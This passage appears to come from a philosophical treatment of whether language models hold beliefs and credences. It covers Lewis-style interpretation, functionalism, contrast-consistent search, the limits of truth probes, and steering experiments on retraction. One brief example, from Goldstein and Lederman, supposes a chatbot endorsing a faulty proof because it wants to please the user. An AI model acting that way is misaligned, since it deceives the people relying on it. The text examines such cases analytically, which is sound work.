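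Human raters reward answers they believe, which may be false. Developers now also reward mathematical answers that a computer can check. This ties the rewards more directly to the truth, but only in subjects where such checks exist.

For the argument to apply to credences, models must have them. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in p from its possible replies to "Is it the case that p?":

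cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Here as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and ds(p) is the total for replies that dissent. The definition leaves out replies such as "I am quite sure" so that we can still ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence. It doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, so a model can have incoherent credences. In practice, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" may be a good enough approximation. Li and colleagues' first-token method is of this kind, so by this definition Qwen's credences in their test are roughly those in the second row of the table.

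The definition allows credences to be incoherent, but it assumes that the probability of assent measures strength of belief. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain who has to answer yes or no may say "yes" every time, and the formula would then assign her a credence of 1. A model's probability of saying "yes" could likewise reflect a policy of giving the more likely answer, or the habits of the people who wrote its training text. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict the account to "revealed belief", since it would assign the wrong credences to a model that lied.

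They do not think the norm of Bayesian updating applies to the models of 2024, because it was unclear what would count as evidence to a model. This reason is less convincing for a model in ProteinWorld, which receives measurements and has to revise its probabilities in response.

Even when a norm of coherence applies to a model, it can be hard to tell whether the model has violated it. A fine-tuned model still has the task of modelling its training text, so contradictory answers may accurately reflect contradictions in that text rather than a failure to be coherent. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues trained a model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. They report that the degree of incoherence in the model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in the text.

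## Functionalist and interpretationist accounts of belief

Many sets of credences can fit an agent's choices. If she has only one of them, some further fact must make it hers. Functionalists look for that fact in what causes her mental states, what those states cause and how they interact. Interpretationists hold that she has the beliefs that the best rationalizing interpretation of her behaviour assigns to her. David Lewis drew on both ideas. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker calls the result the most explicit and well-developed theory he knows of that explains the content of thought by what goes on inside the thinker.

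Both approaches owe something to Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that a belief is a map by which we steer. The marks on a walker's map correspond to the land around her, and she uses them to decide where to turn. The comparison suggests that a belief both represents the world and guides action. An accurate map left in a drawer doesn't guide anyone, and a walker who turns left at every junction isn't steering by a map, even if she gets home.

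### Defining a belief by its role

Lewis started from folk psychology, the mostly unspoken theory that people use to explain one another. According to this theory, seeing rain normally makes people believe that it is raining, and people who believe this and want to stay dry normally take an umbrella. That seems to define a belief in terms of an experience and a desire, which would need definitions of their own. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, explains how Lewis avoided the circle by replacing all the mental terms with variables at once:

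There are states x, y and z such that rain in front of the eyes normally causes x, x normally causes y, and y and z together normally cause the person to take an umbrella.

The experience of rain is whatever state occupies the place of x, the belief that it is raining is whatever occupies the place of y, and the desire to stay dry is whatever occupies the place of z. The statement mentions only rain, umbrellas and causes, so it defines all three states without presupposing any of them. A full definition would include all of folk psychology. No set of states would fit it perfectly, so Lewis accepted the closest fit, provided it was close enough.

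Lewis preferred to apply this method to an agent's whole system of beliefs and desires, and he labelled each system with credences and utilities. Elliott compares these labels to the numbers on a temperature scale. The number in "20 degrees" marks a physical state's place among hotter and colder states. Similarly, a credence of 0.6 in rain marks a state's place among states that would make the agent more or less inclined to take an umbrella. We therefore shouldn't expect to find the number 0.6 itself in the agent's brain or in a network's activations.

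### Interpreting Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including how he would move in circumstances that never arise, but nothing about his beliefs, his desires or what his words mean. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine these other facts, not how a real investigator could discover them. He proposes six principles that a correct interpretation of Karl must more or less satisfy.

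The principle of charity requires us to attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which in our view are roughly the ones we would have had in his place. If he has encountered misleading evidence, we should attribute to him the errors we would have made ourselves. He can also differ from us in ordinary ways, such as having learned to like raw eel.

The rationalization principle requires a person's beliefs and desires to give them good reasons for their actions. The action the person takes at a given moment should have the highest expected utility of all those available, or tie for the highest.

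The other four principles deal with language. Karl should generally want to speak truly and expect the same of others. The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules. A belief should be the same whether we express it in his language or in ours. And what he can be brought to say should normally express what he strongly believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.

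This last principle would support reading a model's credence from its stated probability, but Lewis suspected that it was redundant. He favoured a method in which an interpreter first rationalizes all of Karl's behaviour, treating his speech like any other behaviour, and only then works out what his words mean. By that method, a model's statement that it is 75% confident has no special authority, and the interpreter must ask what beliefs and aims would make the statement sensible to write.

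### What excludes a relabelled assignment

The example of the agent with credences about rain and trains shows how these constraints work. The rival assignment that swaps "late" and "on time" is equally coherent. Suppose that, for the agent, a punctual train has utility 1, a late train 0, and the bus she could take instead 0.5. The expected utility of taking the train is then her credence that it will be on time.

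| Weather she sees | Credence in a punctual train, original | Best choice | Credence in a punctual train, relabelled | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.33 | Bus | 0.67 | Train |
| Dry | 0.75 | Train | 0.25 | Bus |

If she takes the bus in the rain and the train in dry weather, rationalization excludes the relabelled assignment. This holds even if it never rains, provided that what she would have done in the rain also counts. Elliott points out that Lewis's 1974 principles seem to ignore how Karl would have behaved given different evidence, but that Lewis's later work takes this into account. For instance, someone can be afraid of clowns because he would run away if he saw one, even if he never does see one.

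But we could relabel her desires as well. If she wanted the train to be late, the relabelled credences would lead her to exactly the choices she makes. The causes of her credences rule out this interpretation. She eventually sees the train arrive, and a state normally caused by seeing a punctual train is a poor candidate for the belief that the train is late. Charity also counts against it, because nothing in her life would give her a reason to want late trains.

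Relabelling is harder to exclude when the agent could never observe the difference. Take two worlds in which it rains, the train is late and everything else she will ever observe or do is the same. The things she never observes are ordinary in the first world and horrible in the second. Suppose she has credence 0.399 in the first and 0.001 in the second. We can swap the two credences and also swap the utilities of the two worlds. Her total credence in the two worlds is still 0.4, and the expected utility of every option is unchanged. On the new interpretation, she is almost certain that if it rains and the train is late, the things she never observes are horrible.

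Lewis, in *New Work* (1983), used exchanges like this to show that fit with evidence and behaviour is not enough to determine what someone believes. Charity must also rule out the perverse interpretation, because nobody who had lived that person's life would have a reason for such a belief.

Charity in turn depends on which contents are reasonable. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but we would not interpret a jeweller as expecting the rest to be grue. According to Lewis, this is because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't, which makes being green a more natural property. He held that a presumption in favour of natural properties is part of what it is for a state to have content.

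The presumption in favour of the more natural interpretation can be overridden. Someone doing sums might be adding, or might be "quadding", which gives the same answers as addition up to some large number and 5 after that. If nothing else favours either interpretation, she is adding. But she could decide to take up quadding, and then the more natural interpretation would no longer fit.

These constraints don't exclude every rival. The earlier argument from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed that credence 0.6 in rain leads to the same choices as credence 0.8 with adjusted utilities. Observing how the agent responds to evidence doesn't distinguish them either. When she learns E, the second description multiplies every option's expected utility by the same number, p(E)/q(E), so the options keep their order.

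We can decide between the two only by being charitable about her desires, and sometimes this works well. Charity gives the right credence for Aumann's husband, which simplicity did not. If doctors had told us that our wife was as likely to die as to survive, we too would have had credence 0.5 in her survival and would have cared less about money if she died. But charity gives us little basis for choosing between credences of 0.50 and 0.48.

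Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy arises when no interpretation satisfies all the principles and several compromises are equally good. But he denied that two different interpretations could both satisfy them perfectly. A proof that they could, he wrote, would show only that some constraint was still missing. He called this a credo, and it is hard to accept for exact credences, because nothing in folk psychology seems precise enough to supply the missing constraint. His treatment of ties is more helpful. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, suggests that where the best interpretations conflict, we can attribute only what they agree on. For the husband, that might be a credence between 0.45 and 0.55.

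Elliott argues that Lewis's principle of charity, which favours reasonable beliefs, need not make overconfidence impossible to detect. On Elliott's reading of Lewis, fit with the causal role comes first, and charity mainly decides between interpretations that fit equally well. The standard of reasonableness is also modest, since folk psychology allows for a good deal of error. A more serious difficulty is that applying charity to a language model means working out what we would believe and want in its place, and it is hard to imagine being a system that has read a huge amount of text and done little else.

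### Inner states, patterns and dispositions

Lewis thought that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour. His principles of interpretation describe the role these states play, and beliefs are whichever states play it. Many philosophers instead read Lewis as an interpretationist like Davidson, for whom having a belief consists in being open to a certain interpretation. Elliott shows that Lewis rejected this view, and Lewis later called his own 1974 paper too behaviouristic. On Lewis's view, what happens inside a network matters to whether it has beliefs, whereas for a strict interpretationist it matters only as a cause of behaviour.

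Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism ties belief to prediction. A chess computer's next move is much easier to predict by assuming that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move than by calculating what its circuits will do, which is usually hopeless. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and he held that anything whose behaviour it predicts well has beliefs. Wilder adds that the predictions have to come from treating the system as at least somewhat rational, so predictability alone isn't enough. A falling stone is perfectly predictable, but attributing beliefs to it doesn't improve the predictions.

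In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that the patterns of behaviour we describe in terms of beliefs exist objectively, because anyone who ignored them would need a much longer description of the same behaviour. He also accepted that two different interpretations could predict someone's behaviour equally well, with no deeper fact about which was right. His theory therefore explains why it is reasonable to attribute beliefs to a system, but it doesn't imply that the system has a unique set of credences.

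Stalnaker's own account in *Inquiry* (1984) gives the environment a larger role. Roughly, an agent believes that P if she is in a state that, under normal conditions, she would be in only if P were true, and that state disposes her to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if P were true. A tree's rings indicate its age in much the way the first condition describes, but the tree has no beliefs because it does not meet the second.

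Eric Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to match a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that we associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, to look there when she wants a beer and to feel surprised if there is none. A person may have only some of these dispositions, in which case there may be no simple answer to whether she has the belief. A language model could match the verbal part of the stereotype closely, but nobody knows whether it feels surprise.

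Representationalists hold that dispositions are only the effects of belief. Jerry Fodor thought that to believe P is to have a sentence-like representation of P stored in what philosophers call the "belief box", where it functions as a belief. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend a similar view against Schwitzgebel, arguing that psychologists need structured internal representations to explain why people have the dispositions they do. On this view, we could discover a system's beliefs by looking inside it. But a sentence is either in the box or not, so representationalists need a further account of what makes a credence 0.6 rather than 0.8.

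### A monk without preferences

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) imagined a Zen monk looking across a valley. He is confident that the mountain opposite is Everest and not K2, but he is indifferent between all outcomes, so no bet would reveal his confidence. They concluded that preferences cannot define credences, and that we should treat credence as a primitive concept, which we use in theories without defining it in other terms.

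Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, agrees that the example refutes the theory that an agent's present preferences always determine her credences. Two monks could be equally indifferent and still disagree about Everest. If they value a dollar no more than nothing, a bet on Everest is worth the same to both, whatever their credences. But Elliott doubts that many people ever held that theory. Ramsey described a belief as a cause of preferences, so there could be more to a belief than the preferences it happens to cause.

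Functionalists can also appeal to what the monk's states would cause in other circumstances. If he came to want to climb Everest, his credence would lead him to cross the valley. He has also acquired evidence over time, so a charitable interpreter can favour the reading on which he believes what he sees.

Lewis would reply that a state gets its role from what it normally does in members of the same kind. He compares a person to a calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a particular number in a register. A defective calculator in that state still has the number in its register, even if the state doesn't have its usual effects there. Similarly, the monk has a belief about Everest if he is in the state that guides other people to Everest.

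This reply works for a human monk, but it would not work for a species of monks in which no such state had ever guided anyone. A functionalist would then have to rely on the rest of the state's role, such as how it responds to evidence and supports inferences. Language models raise the same problem, because it is unclear what kind a model belongs to. The kind could be all copies of the same weights, all models with the same architecture or all systems that talk. Lewis conceded that an agent's beliefs are indeterminate when the choice of kind affects the interpretation and nothing settles that choice.

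The monk therefore shows that credences can exist without preferences, but not that credence is primitive. Calling credence primitive also doesn't tell us which of the four readings is the best evidence of the model's credence in the claim about Harnby.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

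The machine is a counterexample to any theory on which the right verbal behaviour is enough for belief. It is less of a problem for Lewis, because no single state in the machine does what a belief would do. A person who learns that it is raining enters a state that affects what she says about umbrellas, picnics and trains. In the machine, each of these replies is a separate entry, and changing one would leave the others unchanged. Dennett could reply that no such machine could exist. Even if there were only 100 possible sentences at each turn, a conversation of ten turns could go in 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, ways. He could add that we can therefore learn little from the machine about the talking systems we will actually meet.

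Language models are far too small to store all possible conversations, but they can memorize part of their training text. Research on a small network trained to do modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2) shows that the same system can memorize answers and also learn to calculate them. Goldstein and Levinstein recount in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that Nanda and colleagues found the network first memorized its examples. With more training, it developed a general method, which placed the numbers on a circle and added them there. On the examples it had memorized, its answers alone would not have shown whether it was recalling or calculating.

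### Applying the theories to language models

Murray Shanahan argues that a bare-bones language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of a system's training with the way the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A network could likewise come to represent what is true because this improves its predictions. The reply is correct, but it shows only that a predictor could have beliefs. Researchers need to examine a particular model's mechanism to find out whether it has them.

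Goldstein and Levinstein assess that mechanism against five conditions from theories of representation, and argue that language models meet all five. The conditions are that a system's internal states carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, support recognizable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from selection, such as evolution or training.

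For the condition about structure, they cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with words for the 1's position. After seeing examples of only northerly and easterly positions, the model could label southerly and westerly ones. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the grids, so it wasn't just repeating familiar pairings of words and positions. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from the model's answers. Gurnee and Tegmark found more direct evidence in the activations of Llama-2 models, which contain something like a literal map from which a simple probe could read the locations of cities and landmarks.

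Ramsey also requires that the system steer by its map. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether language models do this, because beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's writing is consistent enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals, and find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. They concentrate on chatbots, but agents that plan and use software now provide much more behaviour to interpret.

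Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) take an interpretationist approach in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* Interpretationists ask which combination of beliefs and desires makes the best sense of what a chatbot does. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a faulty proof is correct. It may believe the proof is correct and want to be truthful, or believe the proof is faulty and want to please. One reply is not enough to tell which. If the chatbot finds the error as soon as the user attributes the proof to somebody else, the second interpretation becomes more plausible, though the new wording may have changed what the chatbot believes.

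David Chalmers introduced the term "quasi-belief" for discussions that don't depend on whether a model's beliefs are genuine. A system has a quasi-belief that P if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of one that believes P. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what his new term means. Programmers can then ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, which affects the commands it will use, without first settling what belief is. Some critics object that models behave too inconsistently for any such interpretation. Chalmers answers that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none on subjects where it is inconsistent.

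The term "quasi-belief" is useful, but it doesn't help to choose between credences. If a model's bets fit a credence of 0.50 with one set of aims and 0.75 with another, they also fit two quasi-credences. Block's machine would have quasi-beliefs too, so anyone who wants to distinguish it from a believer still needs to look at the mechanism.

### Four criteria from one role

In the causal role that Lewis described, the world affects belief through experience, and belief and desire lead to action through intention. Researchers can check whether a credence reading measures a state with this role by testing each part of the role, which gives four criteria.

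Lewis's definition begins "there are states", so something inside the system has to occupy the role. This internal representation doesn't have to be a sentence or be in one place, but the same state should be involved whenever the belief is relevant, which isn't the case in Block's machine.

**Action-guidance.** Beliefs combine with desires to produce behaviour, so if a credence changes while the desires stay the same, choices should shift to fit the new credence. This test can be impossible to carry out on an agent who wants nothing, such as the monk, so finding no effect on choices is not conclusive.

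**Fit with the world.** Under normal conditions, a belief that it is raining results from rain, so such beliefs should usually be true. The corresponding test for credences is calibration, which requires that about 70% of the claims an agent believes to degree 0.7 are true. An agent can fail this criterion more easily than the others and still have beliefs. For example, someone who has lived among liars may have many beliefs that are wrong.

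**Stability.** In Lewis's simplified model, an agent updates by conditionalization, so her credence in A should change only when she learns something relevant to A, and then in the right direction. A state that changed with every irrelevant remark could not guide action from one moment to the next.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a similar list for internal representations: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Folk psychology doesn't specify how much each part of the role matters, probably because people rarely need to separate them. In a network, some parts can be present without others. The probe in the Harnby example returned 0.60, and the activations it reads might represent the town's history accurately. But if a researcher altered those activations and the model's answers and bets stayed the same, the model would not be using that representation to answer or bet.

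## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activations

The ideal training data for a belief probe would be a list of things the model believes, but nobody has such a list. One early method relied on coherence instead of labels for true and false. It searched the model's activations for a quantity that behaved like a credence, in that its values for a statement and the statement's negation added up to one. The quantity it found often tracked truth, but other features of the text satisfied the same test equally well.

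### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They hoped to find a model's latent knowledge even when its output was false, using the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

The method has four steps:

1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
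2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.
3. Normalize the activations. Subtract the average for all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a linear probe p on the results. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds everything up and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

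Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by returning 0.5 for every text, which would be useless, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two outputs toward 0. If the probe returns 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, or 0.05 in total. If it returns 0.5 for both, the losses are 0 and 0.25.

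The trained probe answers a question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the example this gives 0.85, which counts as "yes" because it is above 0.5. But a probe that swapped truth and falsehood would have the same losses. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both ways of reading each probe and kept the more accurate one.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, but left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of these sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for bias toward one label, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that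 model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found something that the misleading prompt didn't affect.

### Any feature of the questions will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two losses do not favour knowledge over anything else. Let h be any feature that is either 0 or 1 for each question. For example, h could be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Now consider a probe that returns h for the "yes" text and 1 − h for the "no" text. Substituting these outputs into the losses gives

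consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0,

because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe's answer to the question is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and all it does is report whether the number of letters is even.

Real probes return numbers strictly between 0 and 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for them. For any probe and any feature g with values 0 and 1, there is another probe that has exactly the same loss and whose answers match g. On every question where the original probe disagrees with g, the new probe subtracts both of the original outputs from 1. For instance, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum was 0.1 above 1 and is now 0.1 below it, so the consistency loss is still 0.01.

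The original confidence loss does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards only outputs near 0. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and corrected it by squaring the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). That minimum is 0.1 for both pairs, so the corrected loss is 0.01 for both.

The construction is a version of the relabelling argument, which showed that many different credences are equally coherent. It proves only that the rival probes exist as mathematical functions. A linear probe may be unable to compute the number of letters from a model's activations. Training may also still find truth if that is the most prominent feature in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also tested what CCS finds in practice.

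### Banana, Shed and Alice

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested CCS probes on activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The texts were film reviews, each with a question about whether it was positive or negative, and each text ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The test used 50 probes that differed only in their starting weights. With the random words added, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes identified the added word every time.

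In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random, and asked for the model's own. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. A version of the T5 model fine-tuned to follow instructions was less affected, but it showed a similar pattern when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. A probe trained with labels could still recover the right answer from the activations.

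The CCS probes may not have found Alice's opinion itself. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

That explanation doesn't work for another experiment, in which Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question. The prompt explained that she disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for such texts, though they did well on other topics. This is a bigger problem for the method than "Banana" and "Shed". A model predicting a character's words has to keep track of what the character thinks, just as a writer does. A character's beliefs can be as coherent as anyone's, so a stricter test of coherence would not exclude them.

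CCS may not owe its successes to coherence. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, without regard to consistency. The two methods' answers agreed more often than expected from their separate accuracies. The paired texts probably explain most of CCS's success, because they make the difference between true and false statements stand out.

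The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the theorems don't depend on the model, so CCS would have the same weakness on a current one. Later researchers have relied more on labelled examples, and they often change the activations to see whether the output changes.

### What labels leave open

Probes trained on labelled claims can be very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and correctly classified 94% of a set of unambiguous truths and lies. So when a model gives a wrong answer, its activations may still distinguish that answer from the right one.

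Labelled claims have to be settled and unambiguous, and for such claims many properties coincide with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "true and easily verifiable online", "true and believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe could get a perfect score by learning any of these instead of truth. The properties no longer coincide on questions such as whether humans have free will or whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. These are the kind of questions we would most like to ask about, but nobody can supply labels for them.

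Something like this happened with probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained in 2023. The training claims included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" but no negations. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. A probe that had learned to detect whether the words in a sentence usually go together would fail in this way, because "Paris", "capital" and "France" go together with or without a "not". Adding negations to the training set is easy, but finding and removing every other property that coincides with truth is much harder.

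Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly would misreport the model's beliefs wherever the model was mistaken, because researchers train the probe on labels that record what is true rather than what the model believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what we know.

A probe can therefore hide a model's overconfidence by correcting it. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of 100 training claims, its activations for them are nearly identical, and only 60 of the claims are true. A well-trained probe will return about 0.60 for all of them, because that is how often claims with those activations are true. The probe reading of 0.60 for the claim about Harnby's charter could likewise have come from a model with a much higher credence in it.

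The results also depend on the kind of probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used activations from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a chain of thought, to predict its final answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, while an attention probe, which learns which tokens' activations to rely on, was right 88% of the time. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. But a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. *Reasoning Theater* rejects this explanation because an attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance. That control isn't conclusive, because random labels have no pattern to compute, and a probe that can compute real answers could still do no better than chance on them.

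### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that an internal representation should meet four standards to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They consider neither accuracy nor coherence enough on its own, and a representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard requires that what we decode be mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. If the representation consists of credences, those credences should do well on a proper scoring rule. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, which would allow for misleading training data, but reasonableness is much harder to test. We can apply the accuracy standard only to settled facts, where other properties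 coincide with truth.

Coherence requires decoded credences to come close to obeying the probability axioms. They should also stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, as with "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method must also work for combinations, so if it can decode "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should be able to decode the two joined by "and". Without some coherence, we couldn't say what the model's view of the world was. Researchers can apply this standard without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. However, coherence isn't enough to identify beliefs because, as with CCS, a probe can give coherent outputs while tracking something other than what the model believes.

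Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. A uniform representation would let us train a probe on facts we know and use it on questions we can't answer. However, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating activations for true statements from those for false ones could differ even between statements about cities and their negations, which is some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that represented truth in a more piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, and what counts as uniform may change as researchers' tools improve. It therefore seems better to treat uniformity as a condition for measuring beliefs easily than for having them.

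Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output, as an agent relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

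Such tests are easier for grammar than for belief. If we change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should write "is" instead of "are". But the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, since true beliefs are as useful for deceiving someone as for informing them.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the activations passed from layer to layer and on individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

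| Standard | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models distinguished strongly between true and false statements |
| Coherence | Moderate in all the models |
| Uniformity | Training on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour |

Single attention heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical theories, including a minimal form of functionalism.

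This is much better evidence than one accurate probe, and it addresses the complaint that nobody had checked the standards together. But the uniformity depended on training with varied data, which would also pick out any other property that coincides with truth in every subject. The result on use is harder to explain away, though how much it supports the claim that the model has beliefs depends on what steering changes.

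### Information that a model does not use

A probe can decode much that has no bearing on what the model does. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, studied technical drawings described in text as lists of lines, circles and other shapes with their coordinates. The task was to say which of eight relations, such as parallel or tangent, held between two shapes. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and guessing would give about 0.125.

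Linear probes on eight models scored between 0.68 and 0.73, while the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such preferences raised the answers' scores only to between 0.14 and 0.38.

Liang and colleagues also trained probes on untrained networks with the same architecture and random weights. These probes scored between 0.48 and 0.55, so training accounted for only part of the original result. On another task (deciding whether a drawing's constraints fixed the positions of all its shapes), probes on the random networks did nearly as well as probes on the trained ones, because they were extracting information that was already in the text. A conventional classifier using the coordinates directly scored about 0.70 on each task.

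Nobody would conclude that a network with random weights has beliefs about geometry, so a probe for truth needs to be tested on such a network as a control. This is especially important if simple features of the wording reveal which claims are true.

Steering did not make the models' answers agree with the probes. Liang and colleagues took three of the models and added a vector pointing from the average activations for "no constraint" to those for "parallel". Even at the greatest strength, at most 7% of the answers changed to "parallel", and random vectors had about the same effect. The researchers also tried patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. After they had corrupted the input, patching in undamaged activations often restored the probe's prediction. This shows that the activations affect the probe, but not whether they affect what the model writes.

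The models may use the information even though steering failed, because they may not store it along a single direction. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on just 400 examples, the models' scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. The fine-tuning may have connected information already in the models to their output, or taught them something new.

### Steering a model into taking back its answer

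In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) found that steering had a large effect on retraction, in which a model gives an answer and then immediately admits that it is wrong. A model might wrongly name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, even though it gives a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They collected wrong answers of this kind, along with correct ones, from Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B, and let each model continue writing after the answer. The models retracted at most about a quarter of the wrong answers, and in some tests fewer than 3%.

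Yang and Jia trained linear probes to distinguish right from wrong answers on three unrelated sets of questions. On the collected answers, the probes were poor at telling which were correct but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. Yang and Jia infer that the probes read the model's belief at that moment, which can differ from what it says when asked separately. If so, the models often fail to retract wrong answers because they believe those answers while giving them.

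For the causal test, Yang and Jia subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones, which gave a "belief" vector. They then added or subtracted this vector only at the last token of the answer. Subtracting it made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and adding it reduced retractions to nearly zero. The vector came from questions unrelated to retraction, so they had not simply trained it to produce the effect.

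Steering affected retraction partly by changing whether the model kept writing after an answer. On the questions about people and their birthplaces, Llama stopped immediately after 74% of its answers without steering. Steering toward "right" raised this to 99%, and steering toward "wrong" cut it to under 1%. Yang and Jia then added the word "is" after each answer to make the model continue. With this change, Llama retracted 57% of its wrong answers without steering and 97% when steered toward "wrong". But steering also made it retract more correct answers, so only about half of the answers it retracted were wrong, compared with 83% without steering.

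A person would behave the same way if we could make them doubt whatever they had just said. The experiment is good evidence that the models use the representation, and it shows that a representation can affect behaviour without being accurate. Whether the representation is a belief about the politician is less clear. It could be a general readiness to stand by an answer, which would also predict retraction and respond to steering in the same way. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether steering also affects other things that depend on the belief, such as what the model goes on to infer about the politician.

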